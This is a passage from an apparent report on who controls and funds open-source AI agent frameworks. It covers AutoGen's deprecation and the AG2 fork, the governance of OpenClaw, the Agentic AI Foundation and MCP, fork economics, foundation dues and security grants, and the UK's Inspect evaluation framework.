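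In return, users get a framework that can save a long job and resume it later, or pause to ask a person for approval. AutoGen's teams had neither feature built in. Microsoft also supplies assistants that analyse old code and draft a migration plan. But some replacements came late. In March 2026 the guide still listed running code on the user's own machine as a planned feature. Microsoft did not announce the Python version of Semantic Kernel's vector stores, which let agents search documents by meaning, until October, six months after version 1.0.

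This was the second major disruption for AutoGen's users. Microsoft Research called version 0.4, released in January 2025, "a complete redesign", and Wang and colleagues list the upgrade from 0.2 as difficult because the format for defining tools had changed. A firm that built on AutoGen in mid-2024 and followed Microsoft's advice throughout would have had to rewrite its agent twice in about two years. Users of other frameworks face similar problems. *SelfHeal* (2026), a study of how developers repair agents, found that version and reference changes dominated the fixes for LangChain agents.

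### The fork

AutoGen's users could also switch to AG2, a fork that two of AutoGen's original creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, started in November 2024. Wang had worked at Microsoft and later moved to Google, according to IBM's *What is AutoGen?*. AG2 promised open governance and told users to install it through "pyautogen", the package name they already knew.

Microsoft's *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion* (2024) states that its team no longer had administrator access to AutoGen's best-known package, and that many of its members could not read or post on the project's original Discord server. Microsoft kept the GitHub repository but not the package name, so a developer who ran the usual install command could get the fork without having chosen it.

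The AG2 fork preserved the older style of AutoGen until July 2026, when it released version 1.0, which AG2 (2026) describes as "not a drop-in upgrade". The old classes moved to a separate package, AG2 Classic. AG2 says that Classic is still maintained and that existing code will keep working if developers switch to that package. AG2 depends on volunteers from several organisations.

AutoGen's users have a funded successor and a fork with regular releases, which is a fairly good outcome by the standards of open source. *Beyond the Grave* (2026) cites a study of 1,932 popular GitHub projects in which a substantial fraction were abandoned within a few years, and some of those continued under new core developers. AutoGen's successor is still active. *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production* (Dresher, 2026) describes a new extension for long-running agents that Microsoft released in December.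 The right to fork protected AutoGen's users, though those who relied on it still had to change packages or rewrite their code.

### Quick answers to bug reports

People often judge a project by how fast it resolves issues. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) examined this for eight projects. The median resolution time ranged from about one day for LlamaIndex to more than ten days for Semantic Kernel and Haystack. In every project the mean was higher than the median, because a minority of issues took far longer than the rest.

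Microsoft stopped developing AutoGen even though it was among the faster projects. Haystack was among the slowest but had the most regular record of commits, going back to 2020. Liu and colleagues measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of each project's monthly commits by their average. Haystack's figure was 49%, while SuperAGI's was 456% because its developers added nearly three million lines of code in 2023 and then almost stopped.

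Resolution times also leave out the issues that matter most here, since the researchers collected only closed ones. If maintainers ignore a report for two years, it isn't counted, and if they abandon the project, its median doesn't change. The sample is also small for some projects. It has 558 closed issues from LangChain, whereas Zhu and colleagues collected 9,019 open and closed ones from the same project. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) compared active and inactive projects among 28 related tools and found that resolution time alone did not clearly separate them.

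### Which measures bear on the next five years

Most of the usual measures looked fine for AutoGen and Semantic Kernel when Microsoft stopped developing them, so the two projects are a rough test of those measures. AutoGen had hundreds of contributors and quick responses. Semantic Kernel had one of the best return rates in Zhang and colleagues' study and the smallest share of bug-fixing commits in Liu and colleagues', which they took as a sign of maturity. AutoGen's stars kept rising after the announcement, from about 50,400 to 60,020 in July 2026, when Atlan's *What is AutoGen?* put the total at roughly five times its successor's. Stars, head counts, contributors per 1,000 stars and median resolution times therefore deserve little weight in a five-year forecast. Return rates deserve some weight, but only if paid contributors are excluded.

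The share of work done by one organisation is more useful because it shows how much upkeep would disappear if that organisation left, although it doesn't show how likely that is. Microsoft still had money and an interest in agents, but it had two overlapping frameworks and wanted only one. Users of a single-company project therefore also have to judge whether the company still needs the project. LangChain's owner sells a platform for managing agents, which gives it a reason to keep maintaining the free framework, but not necessarily to keep old versions working.

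A promise to support the version in use until a stated date is better evidence of durability than general activity, because a company can be very active on a successor while the old version goes unmaintained. By that standard, Semantic Kernel's users are better off than AutoGen's, but their guarantee covers only the next four months. A steady record of commits over several years is also a good sign, while a burst of commits followed by inactivity is a bad one.

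Durability also depends on whether anyone outside the main company knows the code well enough to review changes and has the right to publish a release. None of these studies measures that directly. The AG2 fork had a head start because its founders knew the code and controlled the package name, while most volunteer groups would start without either advantage.

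## Who controls a framework

When AutoGen split, Microsoft kept the repository and the founders of the fork kept the package name, so neither side controlled everything. Control of a framework consists of at least six powers, which different people can hold:

- Whoever merges changes decides what goes into the code.
- Whoever publishes releases decides what people get when they run the install command, which may differ from the code that reviewers saw.
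- The owner of the name can stop others from using it for a rival version.
- Whoever controls the licence can put future versions on different terms. Versions already released stay free on the old terms.
- Whoever sets the roadmap decides which problems get engineers' time and which features disappear.
- The operator of a registry decides which add-ons people can find and install there.

The table compares a typical company project with OpenClaw, which its founder leads, and MCP, which belongs to a foundation with many corporate members.

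| Power | One company | OpenClaw | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging changes | Its employees | Maintainers for each area, with the founder above them | Maintainers for each area, with two lead maintainers above them |
| Publishing releases | The company | The project's maintainers | Maintainers, each for their own area |
| Name | The company | Not specified when the foundation launched | A Linux Foundation company |
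| Licence | The company, for code it owns | The foundation, which promises to keep the MIT licence | Core maintainers, who may approve only open licences |
| Roadmap | The company | The founder | Core and lead maintainers |
| Registry | Often an outside body, such as PyPI's operator | The project, which runs ClawHub | The project, which runs the MCP Registry |

Control of a framework's name matters more than its licence. OpenClaw's MIT licence and MCP's Apache 2.0 licence already let anyone build a closed product from a copy. A switch to closed terms does the most damage when the official project makes it, because the name, the install command and the maintainers all move to the closed version.

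### One company

Ownership by a single company is the simplest arrangement and usually the fastest. The company pays the main engineers, tells them what to work on and normally owns the name. It can also let outsiders take part without giving up this control. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and the project announced formal rules eight months later. Model Context Protocol (2025) set out a process through which anyone could propose a change. The Model Context Protocol governance proposal described the project's hierarchy of maintainers as "effectively how the project decisions are made today", so the rules mostly formalized existing practice. Anthropic could still give the whole protocol away in December 2025, which suggests it had kept a lot of control.

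Outsiders in such a project depend on the owner's business plans, as AutoGen's contributors found.

### A founder and a non-profit

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026 its repository had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Steinberger, who had already spent 13 years building a company and didn't want to build another, joined OpenAI in February 2026. He wrote on his blog that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open and independent, and that OpenAI already sponsored the project and had promised to let him spend time on it.

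OpenAI hired Steinberger, who ran OpenClaw, but didn't buy the project. In the spring, the contributor guide listed him as "Benevolent Dictator", a half-joking open-source title for a founder who has the last word. Other maintainers looked after particular areas, and one person, known as Shadow, was responsible for both ClawHub and all community moderation. One internal check was in *Onboarding and skills for maintainers*, a March guide that told maintainers not to merge their own non-trivial changes without review. The move to a foundation wasn't meant to change who was in charge. The summary of *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026), a This Week in Startups interview with Dave Morin, who helped set up the foundation, said that Steinberger "retains directional control".

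The OpenClaw Foundation launched in July 2026 as a US 501(c)(3) charity. Its first staff were six engineers and four people working on partnerships, finance, community and hiring. The University of Michigan was its largest donor, and OpenAI was another major donor. According to OpenClaw's announcement, the foundation is responsible for providing good governance, finding stable funding and paying maintainers, and "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." The foundation also aims to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral ground for every model and lab.

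Steinberger also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on product improvements shared with OpenClaw. He therefore has the final say over OpenClaw while working for one of the companies it is supposed to be neutral between. Suppose a contributor proposes a feature that automatically sends routine work, such as reading invoices, to whichever company's model is cheapest that day. Users would save money, and OpenAI might lose revenue. Steinberger might well accept the feature, but his employer would have a stake in his decision.

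Non-profits ordinarily handle this through bylaws, which can require someone with a conflict to step aside, reserve some decisions for directors without one, or let the board replace the technical lead. The OpenClaw Foundation does not appear to have published its bylaws, a full list of its directors or any conflict-of-interest rules. Publishing them would be normal. The Rust Foundation, which supports a programming language, and the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports cloud software, both have their bylaws on their websites. The OpenClaw Foundation's annual tax return, which US charities have to make public, should eventually name the directors. For now, outsiders can't tell who could enforce OpenAI's public promise to keep OpenClaw independent.

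### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP to the AAIF, the payments company Block contributed the framework goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md.

InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* describes the AAIF as a directed fund, which is a budget with its own board inside the Linux Foundation. Under the Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* for a sister fund, the x402 Foundation, the fund raises and spends money to support a software project, while the project sits in a separate legal entity. The fund's board can amend its charter only with the Linux Foundation's approval. MCP likewise has its own legal entity, a unit of the Linux Foundation company LF Projects, LLC.

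The governing board decides the AAIF's strategy and budget. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, each member in the top tier, Platinum, has a guaranteed seat. Platinum is limited to eight members, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took every place at the launch, so a ninth company can't buy a guaranteed seat. Members in the next tier, Gold, share one seat, which Zhong Wu of Shopify holds. Associate members have no vote and no representative. In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* listed AWS's David Nalley as chair, a Google manager as treasurer, and nobody from Block.

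The board also appointed a technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member. The Agentic AI Foundation lists Anthropic's representative as chair, Microsoft's as co-chair and the creator of goose as Block's representative. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications. It meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). The board also set up seven working groups on subjects such as security and agent identity. Any member can join these groups, but Platinum and Gold members chair them.

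Block (2025) wrote at the launch that each project's own maintainers and steering committees would make the technical decisions, so none of these bodies is supposed to design the software. A company with a board seat can influence which projects the foundation accepts and what it spends money on, but the seat doesn't give it a vote on the next version of MCP.

A project needs the votes of more than half of all technical committee members, so at least five of the eight, and then the board's final approval. Its developers don't have to belong to a member company. Acceptance doesn't bring them membership or a board seat either, according to the Agentic AI Foundation application guide. The foundation sorts its projects into phases and added a third, Sandbox, in September 2026, because the old rules required wide use in production and so admitted only projects that had already succeeded. Surtani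 (2026), in *Catch Them Early*, explains the new system:

| Phase | What a project needs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Working software, a named active maintainer, and either early outside interest or a credible case that the project should exist | Standard infrastructure but no funding, marketing or security scanning. After 12 months without an application for Growth, the committee discusses archiving it |
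| Growth | Production use by two unaffiliated organisations, six months of commits from at least two organisations, and a written growth plan | A member of the technical committee has to sponsor the plan |
| Impact | Wide-scale use | |

Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, argues that neutral rules are easy to introduce while a project is young but cause fights if introduced later. That seems right, and the Growth rule on commits directly addresses dependence on one company. But the rule sets a low bar, because a project in which one company writes 95% of the code and another writes 5% could meet it.

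By early December 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation hosted ten projects, of which only goose is an agent framework as this report defines the term. The others are protocols, formats, gateways and supporting tools, so the foundation governs the connections between frameworks much more than the frameworks themselves. LangChain, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK remain outside it.

### How MCP dropped its sessions

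In July 2026 MCP underwent its largest revision yet, which mainly removed sessions. Previously, an agent and a server first exchanged opening messages, and the server gave the agent a session number. Each later request had to include that number and reach the same running copy of the server. This was easy for a developer running one copy, but a company running fifty had to route each agent back to the right copy or have all fifty share a store of session records.

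Now each request contains everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. A tool that has to keep information between calls gives the model an identifier to pass back. Our invoice agent might open a draft ledger entry, receive the draft's number, and include that number when it fills in the amount.

A change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) starts as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), which anyone may write. The project's guidelines require an SEP for any change that would break existing software. The proposal needs a sponsor and goes through a draft and a review. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks to discuss proposals and vote, then accept or reject it.

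Removing sessions from the Model Context Protocol took two main proposals. The protocol's index dates the first, to remove the opening handshake, to 18 June 2025, six weeks before the project announced the SEP process. The second, dated 11 March 2026, was *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), which argued that after more than a year, programs still disagreed about what a session meant. Peter Alexander, a core maintainer, sponsored his own proposal, so the sponsor was not an independent check, but the other core maintainers still had to agree.

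The maintainers combined these two proposals with four related ones and fixed the text of the new version on 21 May. Alexander's proposal had taken only ten weeks to get that far. Developers then had ten weeks to test the text against real workloads before the final version came out on 28 July. Model Context Protocol (2026) expected the teams behind the main software development kits to support the new version within that time.

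Everyone else had to adapt at their own expense. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the effect on advertising companies. The maintainers also redesigned an experimental feature for long-running tasks at the same time, so developers who had used it had to change their code too.

The same release limits what the maintainers can do in future. They must now wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before removing it. New features can start as optional extensions, and a change to the specification can't become final until the project has a test for whether software follows it. The maintainers wrote that they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm.

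The roadmap also affects which proposals get this far. Obot's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026), from a company that sells MCP software, reports that proposals matching one of the roadmap's four priorities get faster review, while the rest wait longer and need a stronger justification. A developer whose idea falls outside those priorities may therefore do better to argue for changing the roadmap first.

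### How neutral is the foundation?

On paper, the foundation protects the Model Context Protocol (MCP) from a takeover. Under MCP's governance rules, contributors keep the copyright in their work, so no single company owns it all. The project must release its code and specifications under Apache 2.0 or, by exception, another open licence. LF Projects sets the project's trademark policy and must approve changes to the governance rules. If Anthropic fell out with the other members, it could leave with its engineers and a copy of the code, but it could not take the name or put the official protocol under a closed licence.

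MCP's two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, rank above everyone else in the project, and both work at Anthropic. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April. Paul Carleton, one of the six other core maintainers, was also at Anthropic in February. *MCP in 2026*, a developer's overview, concludes that Anthropic "can no longer unilaterally change the spec" (rajeeja, 2026). That is true of Anthropic as a company, because MCP gives seats to individuals and reserves none for employers.

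Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) contributor ladder, lead maintainers serve for life. They can veto any decision, act alone where core maintainers would need several approvals, and appoint and remove core maintainers. If one lead leaves, the other picks the successor. Only leads can propose changes to these rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers, who owe their positions to the leads, must approve them. The rules refer to the leads as benevolent dictators for life. On paper, MCP is therefore closer to OpenClaw than the phrase "multi-company foundation" suggests, though its rules are public and an outside body must approve changes to them.

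The leads might never use a veto. They are supposed to explain their reasoning in public, and if they regularly overruled engineers from Google or Microsoft, those companies would presumably stop contributing engineers. A small group with a consistent view of the design may also produce a better protocol than a committee of rivals. These are reasons to trust the current leads, but they would have the same power if they were worse at the job.

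MCP also tries to limit corporate influence at lower levels of the project. A new member needs two sponsors from different organisations, which is meant to stop one company from filling the project with its own people. However, a single core or lead maintainer can sponsor someone instead. Even when seats belong to individuals, a company can gain one by hiring the person who holds it. For example, OpenAI hired the person who has the final say on OpenClaw.

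Companies can steer a project without a formal majority. A firm that pays ten engineers to write proposals, build the first working version and attend meetings will shape the result more than a thousand firms that send nobody. The removal of sessions fits this pattern, but it doesn't prove that anyone abused their influence. It mostly helps companies that run large-scale servers, including several Platinum members, and smaller developers were among those who had to rewrite working code. But the technical case was strong, and a disinterested committee might well have made the same choice.

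Nalley, who chairs the board, cites MCP Apps as evidence that neutrality works. OpenAI and Anthropic developed this extension together, and it lets a tool show forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley believes MCP's move to the foundation made the collaboration possible. The foundation may have made cooperation easier, but the companies were already cooperating. OpenAI had adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it, and MCP Apps came out only seven weeks after the foundation launched.

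People who only use agents have the least say. The AAIF's 300 or so members share nine board seats. The owner of the firm with the invoice agent has no seat, although a bad decision could expose her mailbox. She can write a proposal or join a public discussion, but she probably doesn't have the time. In *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's blog, Pineda (2026) concedes that even paying members' route to contributing had "stayed foggy".

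Other foundations have made different choices. The OpenInfra Foundation has a membership class for individuals. The *TAC Charter* of PQCA, a Linux Foundation group that works on cryptography, gives technical committee seats to an academic and project representatives, as well as to the largest corporate members. The AAIF could add similar seats without taking any away from the companies that fund it.

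### When forking keeps owners honest

The threat of a fork may be enough to restrain a project's owners if many people would switch to the fork. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, dropped its open-source licence. Later that month, developers backed by AWS, Google and Oracle started a fork called Valkey at the Linux Foundation. Redis added an open-source licence again in May 2025, probably partly because of competition from Valkey.

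A fork like this has to be worth its cost to the people who would use it. Suppose an owner's decision costs each firm h dollars over the next few years. Moving to a fork costs a firm s, and keeping the fork alive costs F in total, which n firms share equally. A firm gains by leaving only if

h > s + F/n.

If moving to a fork costs each firm $20,000 and 100 firms split its $1 million upkeep, the owner can impose nearly $30,000 of harm on each firm before leaving makes sense. In practice the owner can impose even more, because firms can free-ride on the fork's upkeep and none wants to move first.

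Some parts of a framework are much harder to switch than others. Valkey could replace Redis with little work because it began as the same program and kept the same interface. A fork of an agent framework starts out just as compatible, but it has to keep up with changing models and outside services, and it may drift away from the original, as AG2 did with version 1.0. Developers who switch after that have to redo their tools and permission rules. A fork of OpenClaw would also get the code but not control of the ClawHub registry, so its users might have to look elsewhere for skills if the two projects fell out.

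A protocol is the hardest thing to fork. Anyone can copy MCP's specification in a minute, but the copy is useless until ChatGPT, Claude and thousands of servers support it. Small developers therefore can't credibly threaten to leave, unlike the few large companies that control the products people connect to. If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all switched to a variant, Anthropic's two lead maintainers would keep their veto, but over a much less important protocol. That possibility is probably a stronger check on the leads than any written rule, but it protects other users only when they want the same thing as those companies.

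Much the same is true of OpenClaw. NVIDIA distributes it in a package with its own models, and Microsoft has built a workplace agent on its code. Either company could continue from its own copy if the project began to favour OpenAI. GitHub counted 81,000 forks of OpenClaw in August 2026, but few are likely to be rivals, since GitHub also creates a fork when someone prepares a pull request. Steinberger told GitHub that many companies maintain a fork and don't contribute back. These private forks put little pressure on the project's leaders, who may not know about them, and they take away engineers who might otherwise have argued for a different decision.

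## Who pays for development and upkeep

Anyone can copy a framework for free, but somebody has to pay the engineers who maintain it. For most of the big frameworks, a company pays them, and it sells or hopes to sell something else. Foundations, donors and governments pay for some of the rest.

### Investors and employers

The companies behind LangChain and CrewAI, a framework for teams of cooperating agents, give their frameworks away and sell hosted services to businesses that use them. Investors pay the salaries until sales cover the costs. CrewAI announced $18 million in funding in October 2024. LangChain raised $300 million in 2026 at a valuation of $3 billion. The $300 million would pay a hundred engineers $250,000 a year each for twelve years, though much of it will presumably go to developing and selling the paid products.

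Investors receive shares, which pay off only if the company rises substantially in value. For LangChain's newest investors to triple their money, for example, the company would have to be worth $9 billion, which at ten times revenue means $900 million in annual sales. That revenue would have to come from LangSmith and whatever else LangChain sells, because the framework is free. Venture capital therefore pays for features that attract developers, and for upkeep where a fault would annoy paying customers. LangChain is likely to put off work on parts of the framework that no customer uses. It may also keep new features for the paid service, and if growth is disappointing, it can cut staff or sell itself.

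In 2025 IBM bought DataStax, the company behind Langflow, and Workday bought Flowise, a similar visual tool for building agents. The purchase price goes to the shareholders, so an acquisition doesn't by itself pay for upkeep. It gives the engineers a new employer, which helps if the old one was running out of money, but the project then depends on whether the buyer keeps funding it.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon employ teams to work on their agent frameworks. Each company pays for everything, including dull work that no customer would buy separately, and in return more developers use its models or rent its servers. This is probably the best arrangement for routine upkeep, but even a company that isn't short of money can end it with one internal decision, as Microsoft did with AutoGen.

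### What the Agentic AI Foundation collects

A foundation that charges dues spreads the cost over many companies. When the Agentic AI Foundation launched in December 2025, Rudra (2025), in *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*, reported 18 Gold members paying $200,000 each and 23 Silver members paying $10,000 each:

18 × $200,000 + 23 × $10,000 = $3.83 million.

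The eight Platinum members, at $350,000 each, add $2.8 million, for a total of $6.63 million.

The Agentic AI Foundation's Silver fee depends on the size of the member's parent company. The reported flat fee of $10,000 probably came from the tier's heading on an earlier version of the foundation's members page, but the schedule further down that page listed fees by company size. A firm with fewer than 100 employees pays $5,000 a year if it already belongs to the Linux Foundation, and one with 5,000 or more pays $75,000. Firms that don't already belong pay $5,000 to $20,000 more, presumably because they have to join the Linux Foundation as well. At the rates for existing Linux Foundation members, the 23 Silver members owed between $115,000 and $1.7 million, which puts the foundation's launch income between $6.5 million and $8.1 million.

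Membership then grew quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation announced 18 new Gold and 79 new Silver members in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and added 4 Gold and 27 Silver members in May (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reported another 3 Gold and 33 Silver members in August. Another 7 Gold and 33 Silver members joined in October. Associate members, which are non-profits, universities and government bodies, pay nothing.

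| Tier | Members who have joined | Lowest annual dues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 | $350,000 | $2.8 million |
| Gold | 50 | $200,000 | $10.0 million |
| Silver | 195 | $5,000 | $1.0 million |
| Associate | 51 | $0 | $0 |
| All | 304 | | $13.8 million |

The count is one short of the foundation's reported 305 members. *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the October announcement also gives the number of newcomers as both 58 and 60. Neither discrepancy affects the total much. The Silver rate matters more. Dell and SoftBank, which joined in October, are large enough to owe the top Silver rate, while many other Silver members appear to be small software companies. If the average Silver member pays $20,000, the total is $16.7 million. These annual totals assume that no member has left or negotiated a discount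 from list prices.

### How much reaches maintainers

The Agentic AI Foundation could be spending close to none of its dues on paying maintainers. Its site index for October 2026 lists pages on events, awards, ambassadors and a certification exam, but none on a budget or on paying maintainers. The job titles on its staff page cover management, developer experience, membership, editing and marketing, but not maintenance.

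The parent organisation's accounts are not detailed enough to settle the matter. The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) forecasts spending of $284.8 million for the year, of which $181.9 million, or 64%, is for "project support". That category could include the salaries of engineers or of conference organisers. The Linux kernel is the only software project with its own line, at $8.4 million, or 3% of spending.

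If a tenth of the Agentic AI Foundation's dues went to maintainers, it would come to about $1.4 million, enough to pay five or six engineers $250,000 each. By comparison, the OpenClaw Foundation started with six engineers for a single project.

The dues are still useful if they pay for a project's other needs, such as a legal home, someone to look after its trademark and places for its developers to meet. Maintainers are usually glad not to organise these themselves. Nalley also writes that members contribute code as well as money, and the code is probably worth more. A company that keeps two engineers on MCP full-time spends about $500,000 a year on them, well over the price of Platinum membership. The company pays them directly, so this spending doesn't appear in the foundation's income.

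Membership dues buy some influence over spending at the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's board allocates the budget, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). MCP's maintainers can decide that the protocol needs better tests, but they may have to persuade the board to pay for them. The foundation's earlier members page listed "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects" as a benefit of Platinum membership. The current page instead lists "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy.

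On a web-standards mailing list, one participant said that the membership tiers looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied with links to the fees of two older bodies, the World Wide Web Consortium and the Eclipse Foundation, and said, without giving figures, that such fees mostly pay administrators and managers. Board seats are not proportional to fees. Gold members now owe a total of about $10 million a year and share one board seat, while Platinum members owe a total of $2.8 million and have eight.

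The funding should withstand the loss of any one company, since a departing Platinum member would take only about 2.5% of the total. A general loss of interest in agents would be worse, because it would give many members a reason to leave at the same time. The Stack reported at the time of the launch that other open-source foundations were in financial difficulty as corporate sponsorship declined.

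### Donations, lent engineers and free computing

OpenClaw draws on nearly every kind of help at once. OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation in July 2026 lists these sources:

| Support | From whom |
|---|---|
| Money | University of Michigan, OpenAI, Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company and others |
| Engineers | Tencent, for security, stability and ClawHub; Red Hat, with a team that includes a core maintainer; Microsoft, which contributes code |
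| Inference, meaning free use of AI models | OpenAI |
| Computers for running tests | Blacksmith |
| Hosting and other infrastructure | Vercel, Cloudflare, Convex and GitHub |

Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, has since begun sponsoring the foundation too. Watt (2026) announced the sponsorship in September, in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*.

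The announcement doesn't include donation amounts. The foundation began with ten employees. At $200,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year, so it probably needs at least that much in cash. Its tax return should eventually show its total income, but American charities may leave donors' names out of the public copy. Outsiders may never learn whether the University of Michigan gives slightly more than OpenAI or ten times as much. If one donor provides most of the money, the foundation is much more fragile than its long list of partners suggests.

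Cash is the most flexible form of support because the foundation can spend it on whatever most needs doing. But a large donor can influence the foundation without a contract, because the foundation knows the donor might not renew. It helps that the largest donor is a university, Michigan, which has no model to sell. Michigan has set up an Institute for Agentic Computing around OpenClaw and presumably wants research and prestige from it.

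Lent engineers are less flexible but may do more for upkeep. Tencent's engineers work on security and the skill registry, the kind of work volunteers tend to avoid. But Tencent decides how long they stay, and when they leave, they take their knowledge of the code with them. They also gain influence while they are there. If a lender's engineers are the only people who understand the part of ClawHub that scans new skills, the other maintainers will usually accept their advice about it, even if the official rules give them no special power.

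Free inference saves OpenClaw the list price, which is more than it costs OpenAI to provide. But if the maintainers run most of their tests on free OpenAI models, they will tend to find the faults that affect those models first, even if nobody asks for favourable treatment. The foundation could correct for this by spending some of its cash on tests with other companies' models. It would then also know roughly what its testing would cost if the free inference stopped.

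### Grants for security

Security grants are an exception to funders' general preference for new features. GitHub started its Secure Open Source Fund in November 2024 with $1.25 million for 125 projects. Each project gets $10,000 and three weeks of security training. $10,000 is about two weeks' pay for an engineer on $250,000 a year. The grant can get a project to turn on automatic scanning or write instructions for reporting flaws, but it won't pay for anyone to handle the reports that follow.

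Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, makes larger grants. It has paid for a full-time security specialist at the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI. Most of the frameworks in this report reach their users through PyPI, so funding one specialist there probably protects more agents than spreading the same money over a dozen frameworks.

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) manage the money. It is for open source in general, so agent frameworks compete for it with other projects. Split evenly among a thousand projects, it would come to $12,500 each.

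AWS said the grants were a response to the surge in AI-generated security reports. Several of the donors sell the kind of model that produces those reports, so it seems fair that they help pay for the extra work. They may also gain customers. According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, the money is meant to help maintainers build AI security tools into their normal work, and a maintainer who gets used to a free tool may later have to pay for it.

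All these grants are for a fixed purpose or period. A grant can pay someone to find and fix fifty flaws this year, but the project will have new ones next year.

### Germany's approach

The German government pays for upkeep through its Sovereign Tech Agency, set up in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund. The agency commissions work on software that much other software relies on. By late 2024 it had put more than €20 million into about 60 projects. Early examples included curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, and the package manager for the Ruby programming language. The agency agrees on specific work with people who already know the code and pays them to do it.

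Such software is old, widely used and unexciting, so a company gains little from putting its name on it. An agent framework is a less obvious candidate, because several rich companies want to supply one. The small packages it depends on are a better fit. For the invoice agent, one such package might be the library that extracts text from PDF files, which every framework needs but can't use to attract customers.

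Public funding also has political risks. A new government may have other priorities, and an agency that answers to a ministry can lose its budget for reasons unrelated to software. In April 2025, the United States nearly let funding lapse for the programme that assigns CVE numbers, the standard labels for known security flaws. The government extended the contract when it was within a day of expiring. Security teams around the world had relied on the programme for about 25 years.

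### Inspect, a framework from a government

The British government went further and wrote a framework itself. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, released Inspect in May 2024. Inspect gives a model a set of tasks, supplies it with tools, runs it through several rounds and grades the results. It has much of what an ordinary agent framework has, but it is built to measure agents instead of putting them to work. Like OpenClaw, it uses the MIT licence.

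In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said he hoped Inspect could be a building block for other safety institutes, research organisations and universities. It has become one for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. METR told UK AISI that Inspect was "absolutely central" to its evaluations. It has built its own open-source platform on Inspect and contributes changes back.

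Nobody would guess this from Inspect's stars, of which Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* recorded only 1,281 in about September 2025.

People outside UK AISI have done a good deal of the work on Inspect. According to UK AISI, more than 50 people had contributed by late 2024, including some from other countries' safety institutes and from leading AI companies. By June 2026, Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, was citing contributions from hundreds of users.

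The AI companies' contributions create an unusual conflict of interest, because the institute tests those companies' models. A company that knows the testing software well might do better on the tests. But the code is public anyway, and the institute can keep the test questions private and decide which changes to accept.

The UK government also gains influence by releasing Inspect. OpenUK, which promotes open technology, argues in *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the release made the institute a leader in AI safety and lets it shape the standards other organisations follow. For a medium-sized country with few leading AI companies, that influence may be worth more than the software.

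The cost is mainly salaries. If ten engineers worked on Inspect at £150,000 each, including overheads, they would cost £1.5 million a year. Even twice that would be cheap compared with having every safety institute and research group write its own version.

Inspect has also survived some political change. Its development continued when Britain elected a new governing party two months after the release, and when the institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025. In June 2026 UK AISI announced that it was releasing more of the software behind its evaluations. Still, two and a half years is a short record, and Allaire now has his own organisation, Meridian Labs. If the institute dropped Inspect, METR and the AI companies would have the motive and skill to continue it as a fork.

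Inspect is good evidence that a government can build a framework that experts want to use, but weaker evidence that governments should build frameworks for everybody else. The institute needs Inspect for its own work, so its engineers notice when something breaks and have to fix it. A ministry that paid for a general-purpose agent framework without using it would not be under the same pressure to find and fix problems.

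### The same few sponsors

| Source | Does it fund dull upkeep? | What if a sponsor changes its plans? | What influence does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Where paying customers would notice | The company shrinks or sells itself | Pressure to favour paid products |
| A company's own team | Yes, while the company needs the framework | Work can stop at once | Full control |
| Foundation dues | Shared services, with little sign of paid maintainers | Small loss | A say in budget and strategy for the largest members |
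| Donations | Yes, if the foundation hires maintainers | Depends on how many large donors there are | Informal |
| Lent engineers and computing | Yes, where the lender has an interest | The lender can withdraw them quickly | Through the choice of work |
| Security grants | Security work, for a limited time | The next grant may not come | Choice of projects and tools |
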